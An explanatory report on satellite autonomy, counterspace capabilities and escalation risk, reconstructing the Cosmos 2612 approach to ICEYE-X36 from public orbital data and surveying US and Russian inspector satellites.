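# Autonomy in Space and Counterspace Operations as an Escalation Risk

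## What is being automated in orbit, and why could it matter for war?

Autonomy in space operations is the ability of a satellite to sense, decide and act without a human command for each action. Operators use it to keep spacecraft pointed and powered, to dodge debris and, increasingly, to fly near other satellites. Several militaries also have counterspace capabilities, which are means of disrupting, denying, degrading or destroying space systems. Some of the satellites within reach of these capabilities warn of missile attack or relay orders to nuclear forces. The worry is that a satellite could make a move that no person ordered, another government could interpret it as an attack, and both governments could end up in a worse conflict than either wanted.

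How plausible that is depends a good deal on physics, which makes satellites far clumsier than aircraft.

### How satellites move

A satellite stays up because it keeps falling and missing. ESA's *Types of orbits* (2020), an explainer from the European Space Agency, compares it to an object thrown from a very tall tower so hard that the ground curves away before the object can land. For a circular orbit, the speed this takes depends only on the distance from the center of the Earth:

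v = √(GM/r)

Here r is that distance and GM measures the strength of Earth's gravity (about 398,600 km³/s²). At an altitude of 500 km, the formula gives a speed of about 7.6 km/s, roughly ten times that of a bullet. The satellite's mass is not in the formula, so a shoebox-sized satellite and a bus-sized one travel equally fast at the same altitude.

Low Earth orbit (LEO) extends up to about 2,000 km, and a satellite there circles the Earth in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. Imaging satellites use LEO to be close to what they photograph, and large communications constellations also operate there. Geostationary orbit (GEO) lies about 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays over one point on the ground. Three satellites spaced evenly around GEO can cover nearly the whole planet.

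A satellite cannot slow down, turn round or circle the way an aircraft can. To stop, it would have to shed all 7.6 km/s of its orbital speed, and then it would fall. If it brakes a little, it sinks to a lower orbit, where it moves faster and pulls ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Reesman and Wilson (2020), specialists at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space engineering, compare a satellite to a train that can only go where its tracks lead.

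Engineers price each maneuver in delta-v, the change in velocity that it produces. A satellite leaves the ground with a fixed budget of delta-v, set by its propellant, and turning is especially expensive. Tilting a circular orbit by an angle θ without changing its height costs

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

which at 500 km comes to about 130 m/s for a single degree. The shoebox-sized satellites known as CubeSats generally have no more than about 100 m/s to spend in their whole lives. Larger satellites have more, but Reesman and Wilson put the practical ceiling at around 4,000 m/s, well short of what stopping would take. They also cite a GEO satellite that in 2018 ended up in an orbit tilted 17 degrees too far. Correcting the error used about 40 percent of its lifetime budget.

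Satellites travel fast, but moving them between orbits is slow. Catching up with a satellite on the far side of the same low orbit takes at least four hours and a lot of propellant, and a comparable move in GEO takes days or weeks. Anyone with good tracking data can predict where a satellite will be and notice if it isn't there. Leaders at US Space Command dislike this predictability and have pushed for satellites that maneuver often, though the Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024), The Aerospace Corporation's policy center, asked whether orbital physics allows what they have in mind. Refueling would help satellites maneuver more often. Two Chinese satellites docked and undocked in the second half of 2025, and Samson and Brett (2026) reported in *The Counterspace Surge* that they probably transferred fuel, which would be a first, though China has not commented.

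### Commands from the ground

Controllers send commands to a satellite by radio and receive telemetry, a stream of readings about its condition. A GEO satellite is always in view of its ground station, so the link can stay open. A satellite in LEO passes in and out of view. IEEE's *Satellite ground stations* says it stays above any one station's horizon for a few minutes, and ESA's *Downlink delay* (2015) says an Earth-observing satellite can generally reach its stations for 10 minutes out of every 100. Operators can shorten the gaps by adding stations around the world or, as NASA does for some missions, by relaying signals through another satellite. During the remaining gaps, the satellite carries out commands that controllers stored on board during an earlier pass.

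These gaps have long been a reason for automation, and engineering standards reflect them. ECSS (2025), the body that writes standards for European space projects, requires each mission to set a minimum reaction time for the ground, in hours. No situation, including a fault, may require the ground to react faster, so the satellite must handle anything more urgent on board. To limit unnecessary automatic actions, the standard also bars fault-monitoring software from acting on a single reading. The satellite must report its significant actions to the ground, and controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. American, Russian and Chinese military satellites don't have to follow these rules, but the rules reasonably represent careful civilian practice.

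### What "autonomy" covers

Spacecraft have acted without commands since the beginning of spaceflight. *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a research roadmap from April 2026, describes an approach that would depart from early craft, whose designers fixed every behavior before launch and installed no radio receiver. Those craft carried out their programs fully autonomously but could not adapt them. Discussions of military satellites use the word "autonomous" for at least three quite different things.

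One kind of automation is a fixed rule that triggers an action when a reading crosses a threshold. Collision avoidance is the largest example. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in six months, more than 1,100 a day. The company's threshold is a collision probability of three in ten million, supplemented by criteria for how closely the objects would pass. People chose the threshold and can publish it, as SpaceX did in a filing to its US regulator. Oktenli objects that a probability is an estimate that depends on tracking quality and modeling assumptions, and that crossing the threshold does not settle who has the authority to move a spacecraft.

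With onboard planning, people set a goal and some limits, and the software works out the steps. ECSS ranks this highest of four levels of autonomy, above real-time control from the ground, stored schedules of commands, and actions triggered by events. *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes one design for flying near other spacecraft. A reasoning model turns the mission's aim into a plan of behavior, the system converts the plan into waypoints, and a conventional optimizer computes a path that satisfies safety limits and the laws of motion. Supervisors can inspect and change the plan or the waypoints before the satellite flies them. With such a planner, people may approve the goal without foreseeing the specific path.

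Learned systems get their behavior from training rather than from rules written by engineers. The clearest public case is InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite in LEO. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that it hosted the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, the part of a satellite that governs which way it points. The team trained a neural network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, and then uploaded it to the satellite. Once a second, the network took in 39 numbers describing the satellite's state and set the torque on three small flywheels, whose spin turns the spacecraft. The team varied the simulated satellite during training because neural networks tend to fail in conditions unlike those they have seen. They also surrounded the network with a "Safety Cage", ordinary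 software that compared telemetry with preset limits and would switch the network off if a reading fell outside them. The categories can therefore be mixed, since here a fixed rule guarded a learned controller.

A later experiment, *Learning in Orbit* (2026), trained an image-reading model aboard a spacecraft and used it to steer the spacecraft's pointing. In both tests, the learned component changed the spacecraft's orientation but not its orbit. Neither test involved a neural network deciding to approach a foreign satellite, and neither result is evidence that militaries have fielded a system that does this.

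Much of the automation that matters for war runs on the ground. Radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and computers combine the observations into a catalog, predict future positions and check for departures from the prediction. This work is part of space domain awareness, which means tracking objects and working out what they are doing and why. An error in ground software first produces a mistaken belief in an operations center, which a person can still question, whereas an error in satellite software may move the satellite before anyone can intervene. A system that passes a computed warning straight to a thruster combines these problems, because a false warning can trigger a maneuver that nobody has reviewed.

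### Counterspace capabilities

A satellite's movements attract more suspicion because ways to attack satellites exist. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), a US foundation's annual survey of public information, covers 13 countries and sorts their capabilities into five categories. The examples below come from the previous edition, Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), except for the count of cyber operations, which comes from Samson and Brett.

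| Category | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Co-orbital | A weapon already in orbit maneuvers to reach its target | Russia has released two small "sub-satellites" at high speed, which suggests weapons work |
| Direct-ascent | A missile from Earth hits a satellite without first entering orbit | Russia's Nudol missile, which hit a satellite in LEO in November 2021 |
| Electronic warfare | Radio signals drown out or imitate a satellite's own | The US Counter Communications System, which jams signals going up to GEO communications satellites |
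| Directed energy | A laser or other beam dazzles or damages a satellite | Russia's Peresvet, a mobile laser for dazzling satellites |
| Cyber | Intruders attack the computers and networks behind a space service | 161 operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war from February 2022 to March 2025 |

In active conflicts, countries have so far used only non-destructive counterspace methods. But destructive anti-satellite tests have created 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

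The co-orbital category is the hardest to interpret, because a satellite built to inspect or repair others needs many of the same skills as one built to attack them. The category is also changing quickly. The foundation's 2025 survey found no acknowledged American program to develop co-orbital weapons. In September 2026 the US Space Force said that it operates weapons in orbit and that its aim is deterrence (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*). Two months earlier, *True Anomaly Details 'Space Pursuit' in Victus Haze Mission* (Jewett, 2026) described one American spacecraft pursuing another in a military exercise.

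The main military argument for letting satellites react by themselves is that controllers may not have time to respond to an attack. Reesman and Wilson estimate that a direct-ascent missile can reach low Earth orbit in under 10 minutes. A satellite that is in contact with its controllers for 10 minutes in every 100 could easily be out of contact for the missile's whole flight. The argument is weaker for attacks by other satellites, which usually take much longer to set up. But an attacker that has already spent weeks getting into position may need only a small final burn.

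### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists distinguish its forms by what the people responsible intended.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line, usually because it expects to gain, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In 1950 UN forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and China entered the war. In accidental escalation, the first act is itself unintended. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the British bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid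 contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to stop a side that does not realize it is escalating. That side needs information about what its opponent fears. Accidental escalation calls for better engineering and procedures.

Automation makes the boundary between inadvertent and accidental escalation harder to draw. Suppose operators write and switch on an avoidance rule, the rule works as designed, and a rival reads the resulting maneuver as hostile. This escalation seems better described as inadvertent, because people chose the rule even though nobody chose that particular maneuver. If a bad sensor reading or a faulty controller caused the maneuver, the escalation is accidental. A foreign analyst with a telescope would see the same maneuver in either case, or if a commander had ordered it.

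### The feared chain

Analysts worry that a satellite could autonomously move close to another country's satellite, and that observers in that country could misread the move as the start of an attack. The observers, or an automated defense acting before they can, could respond by maneuvering, jamming or striking. If the satellite at risk also serves nuclear forces, one side or the other could fear that it is losing its warning of a nuclear attack or its ability to respond to one.

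Each link in this chain needs its own evidence. The Starlink figures show that satellites move under automated rules in very large numbers, but not that any government has mistaken such a move for a threat. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a British startup, Shield Space, that wants to protect satellites with swarms of up to 100 autonomous, laser-armed CubeSats. This is good evidence of interest in automated response, but it does not show that any such system is in service. The time available to respond also depends on the move. An approach that takes a week leaves time for a telephone call, but a sudden burn by a satellite that is already close may not.

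History also gives reason for doubt. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is strong evidence against scenarios in which machines start a war without leaders' approval. It is weaker evidence against inadvertent escalation in the sense used here, because leaders do authorize the steps, as China's did when it intervened in Korea, but misjudge how the other side will take them.

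## How does one satellite approach another, and what can observers tell?

In October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, approached the commercial radar satellite ICEYE-X36, stayed near it for almost two days and then moved away. Engineers call this a rendezvous and proximity operation (RPO), a series of maneuvers that brings one satellite close to another object and keeps it there for a time. The US military publishes orbital data on both satellites, so outsiders could follow the approach as it happened. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) later used the same data to reconstruct the approach and test whether it could have happened by chance.

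ICEYE-X36 weighs about 90 kg and makes images with radar, which works at night and through cloud. It belongs to the American arm of ICEYE, a company founded in Finland that sells imagery to Ukraine's defense ministry. A Ukrainian official said it was unclear whether this particular satellite serves Ukraine, as Novelly reported in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (2026). The public knows very little about Cosmos 2612. Russia launched it from Plesetsk on 16 April 2026 with five other satellites and has not disclosed the purpose of any of them.

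### What public orbital data contain

The data come as two-line element sets, short blocks of numbers that describe a satellite's orbit at one moment. SatNOGS's *ICEYE-X36*, an entry in a public satellite database, reproduces one from 3 December 2026. It gives the inclination, the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator, as 97.8567 degrees, and the mean motion as 15.08 laps of the Earth per day. The time a satellite takes to complete a lap determines its average distance from the Earth's center, so the altitude can be calculated from the mean motion and is about 542 km here. The set also gives the shape of the orbit (nearly circular), the satellite's position along it and the effect of air drag.

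Another entry, the right ascension of the ascending node, gives the direction in which the tilted orbit faces. Together with the inclination, it fixes the orbital plane, the flat surface in which the satellite travels. The value changes even if the satellite never fires its engine, because the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane. *ICEYE-X36*, a page on the satellite-tracking site N2YO, gives a value of 9.8 degrees for 18 August. By 3 December the value was 119.3 degrees, so the plane had turned by about one degree a day without using propellant. The rate depends on the orbit's altitude and inclination, so a patient operator can line up two planes using little propellant.

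Militaries do not usually announce their maneuvers, so observers look for jumps between consecutive element sets. Buitrago Montenegro used about 1,350 sets covering April to October 2026, three or four a day for each satellite, and flagged any change far outside a satellite's normal scatter. This method gives only a minimum delta-v, because several burns between two sets look like one and opposing burns partly cancel.

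### The stages of the approach

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | What Cosmos 2612 did | Minimum delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane match | 15–16 May | Tilted its orbit by 0.886° | 117.4 m/s |
| Drift | From 30 September | Climbed about 47 km, so that ICEYE-X36 gained on it | 25.5 m/s |
| Orbit matching | 7–12 October | Corrected its tilt and came down about 48 km | 30.8 m/s |
| Approach, proximity and retreat | 15–21 October | Dipped to catch up, stayed close, then climbed to fall back | 5.7 m/s |

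These add up to about 179 m/s. The total is at least 174 to 180 m/s, depending on how one counts opposing burns and very small ones, which is well above a typical CubeSat's lifetime delta-v budget.

**Plane match.** Two satellites at the same altitude but in different planes cross paths twice per lap and fly apart in between. At this altitude, a difference of one degree separates them by up to 120 km, so a satellite that wants to stay beside another has to get into its plane. In mid-April the two planes were about 3 degrees apart. Because the satellites had different inclinations, their planes swiveled at different rates, and by mid-May the angle had fallen to about 0.9 degrees without a burn. Nearly all of what remained was the difference in inclination. Cosmos 2612 then removed it, going from 96.96 to 97.86 degrees, within a few hundredths of a degree of its neighbor. With an orbital speed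 v of 7,590 m/s and a change in inclination Δi of 0.886 degrees, the cost was

Δv = 2v sin(Δi/2) = 2 × 7,590 × sin(0.443°) ≈ 117 m/s

Turning the plane by the full 3 degrees in April would have required a velocity change of about 400 m/s. Buitrago Montenegro thinks the sequence suggests that the operators used the natural swivel on purpose, though the analysis does not demonstrate this.

The change of inclination used far more fuel than any other step, and specialists disagreed about what it meant. Three of Cosmos 2612's sister satellites made similar changes that month. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* reported specialists' doubts in June. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell pointed out that many satellites use this range of altitudes, and that a satellite following ICEYE-X36 would have to stay within a few hundred kilometers of it,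 which none of the Russian ones was doing. Marco Langbroek, who tracks spy satellites from the Netherlands, noted that ICEYE operates more than 40 satellites, so a close approach to one was probably a coincidence. Bart Hendrickx, a researcher of the Russian space program, wondered why anyone would need five satellites for the job. The analyst Greg Gillinger, however, told Supercluster that he assumed nobody would use that much fuel to change inclination by accident.

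The skeptics had a reasonable case at the time. A large burn shows that an operator wanted its satellite in a certain orbital plane, but the same plane has many uses, including ordinary imaging of the Earth.

**Drift.** Through the summer Cosmos 2612 was in nearly the right plane and at nearly the right altitude, but usually somewhere else along the orbit. On 30 September it climbed from 541 to 588 km, into a slower orbit. A satellite that is higher by Δa falls behind by

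3πΔa

on every lap. (The time per lap grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the Earth's center, so a small fractional increase in distance makes the lap longer by one and a half times that fraction. Multiplying the delay by the orbital speed gives the result.) For a height difference of 47.5 km, that is about 450 km per lap.

Cosmos 2612 now completed 14.923 laps a day and ICEYE-X36 completed 15.077. The faster satellite gained a full lap, and so passed the slower one, every

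1 / (15.077 − 14.923) ≈ 6.5 days

The element sets support this. The satellites passed each other on 5 October at 12:28 UTC and again almost exactly 6.5 days later, on 12 October at 00:30. Each time they were about 54 km apart, mostly in altitude, and their relative speed was over 90 m/s. The angle between their orbital planes had grown to 0.23 degrees over the summer. The extra height also changed how fast the Russian satellite's plane rotated, which reduced that angle to about 0.06 degrees.

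**Orbit matching.** Between 10 and 12 October, Cosmos 2612 came back down. The timing of the descent put it about 454 km behind ICEYE-X36. The two satellites now had almost the same orbit, so the gap between them barely changed for two days. A pause like this gives controllers time to measure the new orbit before they commit to moving closer, although nobody outside Russia knows whether that was the reason.

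**Approach.** On 15 October the satellite dipped about 2.4 km below its target's altitude. By the same rule, it now gained 3π × 2.4 km, or about 23 km, on its target each orbit, which is about 340 km a day. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites with its own radars, observed a similar approach, telling Novelly that the separation had shrunk from over 200 miles (320 km) to about 3 miles (5 km) in a day.

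From the afternoon of 16 October, the satellites stayed within 5 km of each other for 41.4 consecutive hours, and within 1 km for the last 14.6 of those hours. They were closest at 06:33 UTC on 18 October, when the distance between them was under 0.79 km with 95 percent confidence. At that moment, both were traveling at 7.6 km/s, and their relative speed was about 0.08 m/s, or less than 300 meters an hour.

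**Retreat.** Cosmos 2612 then climbed about 2.5 km above its neighbor and fell behind, and on 20 October it was about 480 km away. A week later it was 494 km away and still in nearly the same orbit. At its October pace, it could return in about a day and a half.

The plane match in May used about two thirds of the delta-v, five months before anything alarming happened. The approach and retreat together used about 3 percent, and the final run needed only small burns and about a day. An observer relying on a large burn to signal an imminent approach would therefore have seen it far too early to interpret.

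### Could it have been a coincidence?

Satellites in similar orbits sometimes drift close together, so Buitrago Montenegro set up a formal test. The null hypothesis was that both satellites were coasting, and that gravity and drag had brought them together. The alternative was that at least one had maneuvered to produce the encounter.

Testing this requires knowing how wrong a prediction from public data normally is. Element sets do not state their own uncertainty, so the analysis measured it. It took periods without maneuvers, used each element set to predict where the satellite would be some days later, and compared the prediction with the element set published for that later time. For the distance between the two satellites, 95 percent of errors should fall below these values:

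| Days ahead | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (km) | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3.05 | 18.0 | 87.6 |

The next step was to simulate both satellites coasting forward from various times before the closest approach, using the latest element sets available at each time. If the predicted relative position was off by more than three times the expected error, coincidence was rejected. This threshold is cautious. The worst of 5,087 predictions from quiet periods was off by 2.25 times the expected error, so none would have triggered a false rejection.

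Predictions that assumed the satellites coasted, without maneuvering, reproduced the encounter when they started 18 or 36 hours beforehand. This was expected, because the satellites were already close together by then. Every prediction that started two or more days beforehand missed by 16 to 195 times the expected error. The predictions from three and five days before are the most informative. In those, the satellites were about 340 km apart at the time of the encounter and spent no time within 5 km of each other. The predictions from seven and ten days before had errors too large to show whether later maneuvers had brought the satellites closer.

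To find out which satellite was responsible, Buitrago Montenegro removed the maneuvers of one satellite at a time. When Cosmos 2612 coasted and ICEYE-X36 followed its actual path, the result was off by 29 to 367 times the expected error at every starting point that had ruled out coincidence. When ICEYE-X36 coasted instead, the difference was at most 1.2 times the expected error. Over seven months, the largest change detected in ICEYE-X36's motion was 0.68 m/s, and most changes were small enough that they may be noise in the data. The retreat also took maneuvers. Without further burns, the satellites would have stayed within 5 km of each other for 75 to 95 hours of the four days around the closest approach, compared with the 41.6 hours observed.

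The analysis includes negative controls, which are cases where the method should not find a deliberate approach. The method classified the 12 October pass as natural coasting. The 5 October pass did depend on an earlier burn, the climb on 30 September, but the method did not classify it as a proximity event because the satellites never came within 5 km of each other. The method also classified simulated encounters correctly. Four simulated satellites drifted naturally to within 150 to 260 meters of their neighbors and spent about ten hours within 5 km, and the method did not count these as deliberate approaches. It did count three satellites that maneuvered into position. These checks are useful but limited, because both real controls involve the same two satellites and the simulated data are cleaner than real element sets. They cannot establish how often the method would raise a false alarm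 across the thousands of other satellites in orbit.

Buitrago Montenegro also disclosed a weakness that many authors would have been tempted to leave out. The decision rules were fixed before the first run on real data, and with those rules the verdict was that the encounter had required maneuvers but that nobody could attribute it to either satellite. Two rules then changed:

- One rule had required the observed encounter to be closer than the coasting prediction at every starting point, by more than the margin of error. At some starting points the margin was larger than the predicted distance itself, so no encounter could have passed. The revised rule uses only the starting points at which the test could succeed.
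- Another had attributed the encounter to whichever satellite the maneuver detector flagged. The detector had flagged both, because it picked up tiny changes in ICEYE-X36 at the same rate as in quiet months. The author replaced this rule with the test that removes one satellite's maneuvers at a time.

Changing rules after seeing a result can bias a test toward the expected answer, so the attribution deserves less credit than one from a fully pre-planned test. The change doesn't seem to have mattered much here. The rule for rejecting coincidence stayed the same, and 18 combinations of thresholds all produced the same result. The gap between the two satellites is also so large that it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would lead to ICEYE-X36 being identified instead. The 47 km climb and later descent are visible in the raw element sets without statistical analysis.

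Langbroek withdrew his earlier doubts in SatTrackCam Leiden's *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (2026), posted on 17 October as the two satellites were approaching each other. He cited a series of maneuvers on 30 September and 12, 15 and 16 October that had matched the Russian satellite's altitude, orbital shape and period to those of ICEYE-X36.

### How close did they get?

The most dramatic published figure for a close approach is 26 meters. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) took it from Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36*, a web page that automatically calculates close approaches from public element sets. Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close to a radar satellite* (2026) repeated the figure from a Russian launch analyst.

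Orbital Radar dates the 26-meter approach to 16:07 UTC on 19 October, but according to Buitrago Montenegro's reconstruction, Cosmos 2612 had by then been more than 5 km away for over a day. The site probably used element sets from before the retreat and assumed that both satellites would keep coasting, which would have left them side by side. On the same page, Orbital Radar also lists distances of 136 m, 578 m and 7.82 km for the pair and warns that element sets have "kilometre-scale uncertainty". The 26-meter figure was calculated from data too imprecise to support it and should not be treated as a measurement.

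Other sources give more careful estimates. Langbroek put the separation at between 26 and 470 meters at 01:35 UTC on 18 October, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). Buitrago Montenegro calculated 650 meters for the same minute. LeoLabs estimated about 500 meters for part of the encounter but cautioned that the repeated maneuvers and the viewing angles made this uncertain. An image from the satellite company Vantor, reproduced in Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), shows the two satellites just over 1 km apart, possibly not at their closest. Even the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, relied on outside trackers. Its article *Российский военный спутник "Космос-2612" догнал аппарат ICEYE-X36, который шпионит для Украины* (2026) gave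 a distance of a few hundred meters or less and noted that errors in public data make the exact figure hard to establish.

These figures conflict less than they appear to, because some refer to different moments in an encounter that lasted almost two days, and all of the estimates for the closest hours have margins of error of hundreds of meters. Buitrago Montenegro's own calculation for the closest moment gave 39 meters, with an uncertainty of 750 meters, so the analysis reports only the sum, an upper limit of 0.79 km. The data are consistent with a true distance of 30 meters or 700 meters.

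Better calculations cannot fix this. A satellite covers 760 meters in a tenth of a second, so a tiny timing error becomes a large position error. The element sets also go out of date as soon as a satellite maneuvers. At closest approach, the newest set was about 2 hours old for one satellite and about 13 hours old for the other. On 16 October, for example, the element set from 04:40 implied that Cosmos 2612 would overtake ICEYE-X36 and get about 100 km ahead. The next set, from 14:14, placed it about 3 km behind. Software that relied on the earlier set would have reported a flyby that never happened.

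The danger of the maneuver depends partly on whether the distance was 30 or 700 meters. Aaron Brynildson, a space law professor, told Novelly that there is no strict legal limit, but countries generally keep their satellites at least six miles (10 km) apart. He added that a collision becomes much more likely if both satellites move at once. Buitrago Montenegro did not calculate a probability of collision because public element sets lack the formal statement of uncertainty that the calculation requires.

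Governments with their own sensors may well know the answer. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, said that the American military had tracked the encounter as it unfolded, as Harper reported in *Space Force chief* (2026), but he did not give a distance. Outsiders were fortunate to have any data, because the US catalog can omit satellites for national security reasons. They could not reconstruct an approach involving an omitted satellite in this way.

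### Consent, purpose and control

The orbits show that Cosmos 2612 maneuvered to reach ICEYE-X36, stayed near it and left, but they omit several of the things a government would most want to know.

Tracking data cannot show whether ICEYE consented to the approach to ICEYE-X36, because an inspection arranged by both operators would have produced the same tracks. Langbroek described the approach as "completely non-consensual", and Eckel's *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* reported on 22 October that American officials had publicly accused Russia of threatening the satellite. ICEYE very probably did not agree to the approach, since it supplies a country with which Russia is at war, but that conclusion comes from politics and context. ICEYE-X36 did not move away, but this does not show consent either, since its operators might have been unaware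 of the approach, unable to avoid it or content to let it happen. ICEYE declined to comment when Novelly asked.

Observers also can't tell the purpose from the tracks. That night, Langbroek wondered whether he was watching the start of the first real attack by one satellite on another. Schiess later interpreted the episode as a message that Russia has the capability. Space Scout suggested that Russia wanted to demonstrate that it could deliver a weapon, and perhaps to intimidate companies thinking of helping Ukraine. Georgy Trishkin, the launch analyst quoted by Meduza, theorized that Russia was trying to make the target waste fuel on dodging. ICEYE-X36 made no sizable maneuver, so if that was the plan, it failed on this occasion. The other explanations all fit the same orbit, as does the possibility that Russia only wanted a close look at the satellite.

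Harm is also hard to detect from a distance. The public data contain no sign of contact, and the element set from December shows ICEYE-X36 in nearly the same orbit as before. But blinding a satellite's sensor or jamming its receiver would not change its orbit. Langbroek pointed out that if the satellite had stopped working that night, everyone would have suspected Cosmos 2612 but would have had difficulty proving it was responsible.

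Finally, observers cannot tell from the data whether a person or a program chose the burns. Most of the operation was slow enough for people to plan every step, with four and a half months between the plane match and the climb, twelve days of drifting, and two days of waiting at a distance. Onboard autonomy would have been most useful during the hours within 1 km, when a satellite may need to measure its neighbor's position and correct its own between contacts with the ground. But at a relative speed of 0.08 m/s, controllers could also have managed with occasional commands. Frequent small corrections might suggest that software was steering using the satellite's own sensors, but public element sets typically arrive six to eight hours apart, which is too infrequent to distinguish such corrections. Answering this would require the satellite's command logs and flight software, which Russia has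 not published.

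## What have military inspector satellites done, and why is their purpose unclear?

Cosmos 2612 drew attention because it approached a commercial satellite, but military satellites have been approaching one another for more than a decade. The United States and Russia both operate inspector satellites, which approach and observe other satellites, and China has practiced similar maneuvers. All three governments have said little about their own satellites, though they have commented extensively on those of other countries.

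### The United States

The Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP) is a family of American satellites that inspect other satellites in GEO. The US launched the first pair in July 2014 and further pairs in 2016, 2022 and February 2026. It retired one satellite in 2023 and plans two more for 2027. The US has disclosed their general mission but keeps their capabilities and cost secret.

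They fly in near-geosynchronous orbits, so they drift slowly past the satellites in the GEO belt. The drift rule from the Cosmos 2612 case applies here too. A satellite 50 km below GEO gains 3π × 50 km, or about 470 km, on its neighbors each day, which is 0.64 degrees of the belt. It would pass every satellite in GEO in about a year and a half without using propellant. Changing altitude by 50 km, either to start drifting or to stop beside something interesting, costs only

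Δv = vΔa/(2a) ≈ 1.8 m/s

where v is the orbital speed in GEO (3.07 km/s), Δa is the change in altitude and a is the distance from the center of the Earth (42,164 km). Many such stops still add up. Fuel limits how much the GSSAP satellites can maneuver, and their manufacturer has a contract to fit refueling valves to future ones.

One GSSAP satellite, USA 270, approached two Chinese satellites in GEO for a closer look. In 2023 Chinese researchers reported 14 American approaches to Chinese satellites over two years. Chinese astronomers track the GSSAP satellites well enough to predict what they will observe, and some Chinese satellites have changed orbit to observe the approaching satellite or to make its observations harder. As far as the public record shows, none of these encounters caused a crisis. This is some evidence that both militaries have come to tolerate inspection in GEO, at least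 in peacetime.

In the first week of September 2026, the US rehearsed maneuvers on a larger scale. U.S. Space Command's *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts* (2026) describes Apollo Maneuvers, the command's first exercise with real spacecraft. Working with allied and commercial partners, the command coordinated maneuvers in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits and collected data on how to service satellites. General Stephen Whiting, who leads the command, argued that a satellite in a predictable orbit is an easy target.

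Chinese state media portrayed the exercise as preparation for attack. 凤凰网's *外媒：“星球大战”已拉开帷幕* (2026) carried a report in which Wei Dongxu, a military commentator for the state broadcaster, accused the command of using wordplay to play down the exercise's offensive side. Wei said that American forces were practicing using the X-37B, an uncrewed spaceplane, and "killer satellites" to monitor and damage other countries' satellites. Wei inferred this from the tasks the command had announced, none of which was an attack. This is a worst-case reading, but the skills on the list would be useful in an attack.

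### Russia

Russia has moved two satellites, Luch and Luch 2, around the GEO belt. Secure World Foundation's 2025 survey charted both satellites' movements, and the 2026 edition records the end of Luch's travels. According to SpaceNews, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that at least two Russian satellites in GEO are probably used for spying but may also have other purposes.

Espionage is plausible because signals from ground stations spread out on their way to GEO. A 3-meter dish transmitting at 14 GHz, a common frequency for satellite communications, produces a beam about half a degree wide. At GEO the beam is roughly 300 km across, so a satellite 100 km from the intended receiver can still pick up the signal. Some of the intercepted data could be readable, since Secure World Foundation documented GEO communications satellites that do not encrypt their data.

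Russia runs a program called Nivelir in low Earth orbit. In a typical mission, a larger satellite carries a small inspector inside it, and in some cases the inspector has released an object of its own. Since 2019, Russia has launched four of the larger satellites into the orbital planes of American government satellites.

| Russian satellite | Launch | American satellite in the same plane | What is known of the distance |
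|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2542 | 25 November 2019 | USA 245, probably a large imaging satellite | Came within 30 km |
| Cosmos 2558 | 1 August 2022 | USA 326, launched six months earlier | About 60 km, with periodic close passes by March 2023 |
| Cosmos 2576 | 16 May 2024 | USA 314 | Same plane |
| Cosmos 2588 | 23 May 2025 | USA 338, probably an imaging satellite | 93.9 km at closest, about every four days |

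In the first of these missions, Cosmos 2542 released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543, on 6 December 2019. Three days later the American satellite USA 245 changed its orbit, apparently to avoid Cosmos 2543, which made several passes near it and then moved away. On 15 July 2020 Cosmos 2543 released an object at a speed that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell put at 140 to 180 m/s. U.S. Space Command called this a test of an anti-satellite weapon.

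Russia rejects this account. Its foreign ministry said that its satellite had not threatened the American one or broken any norm of international law. After Pentagon officials called Cosmos 2576 a likely weapon, the ministry later described it as part of normal space operations. In The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026), the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the accusation that Moscow is developing anti-satellite weapons was "absurd". Her denial is very hard to believe, because Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021.

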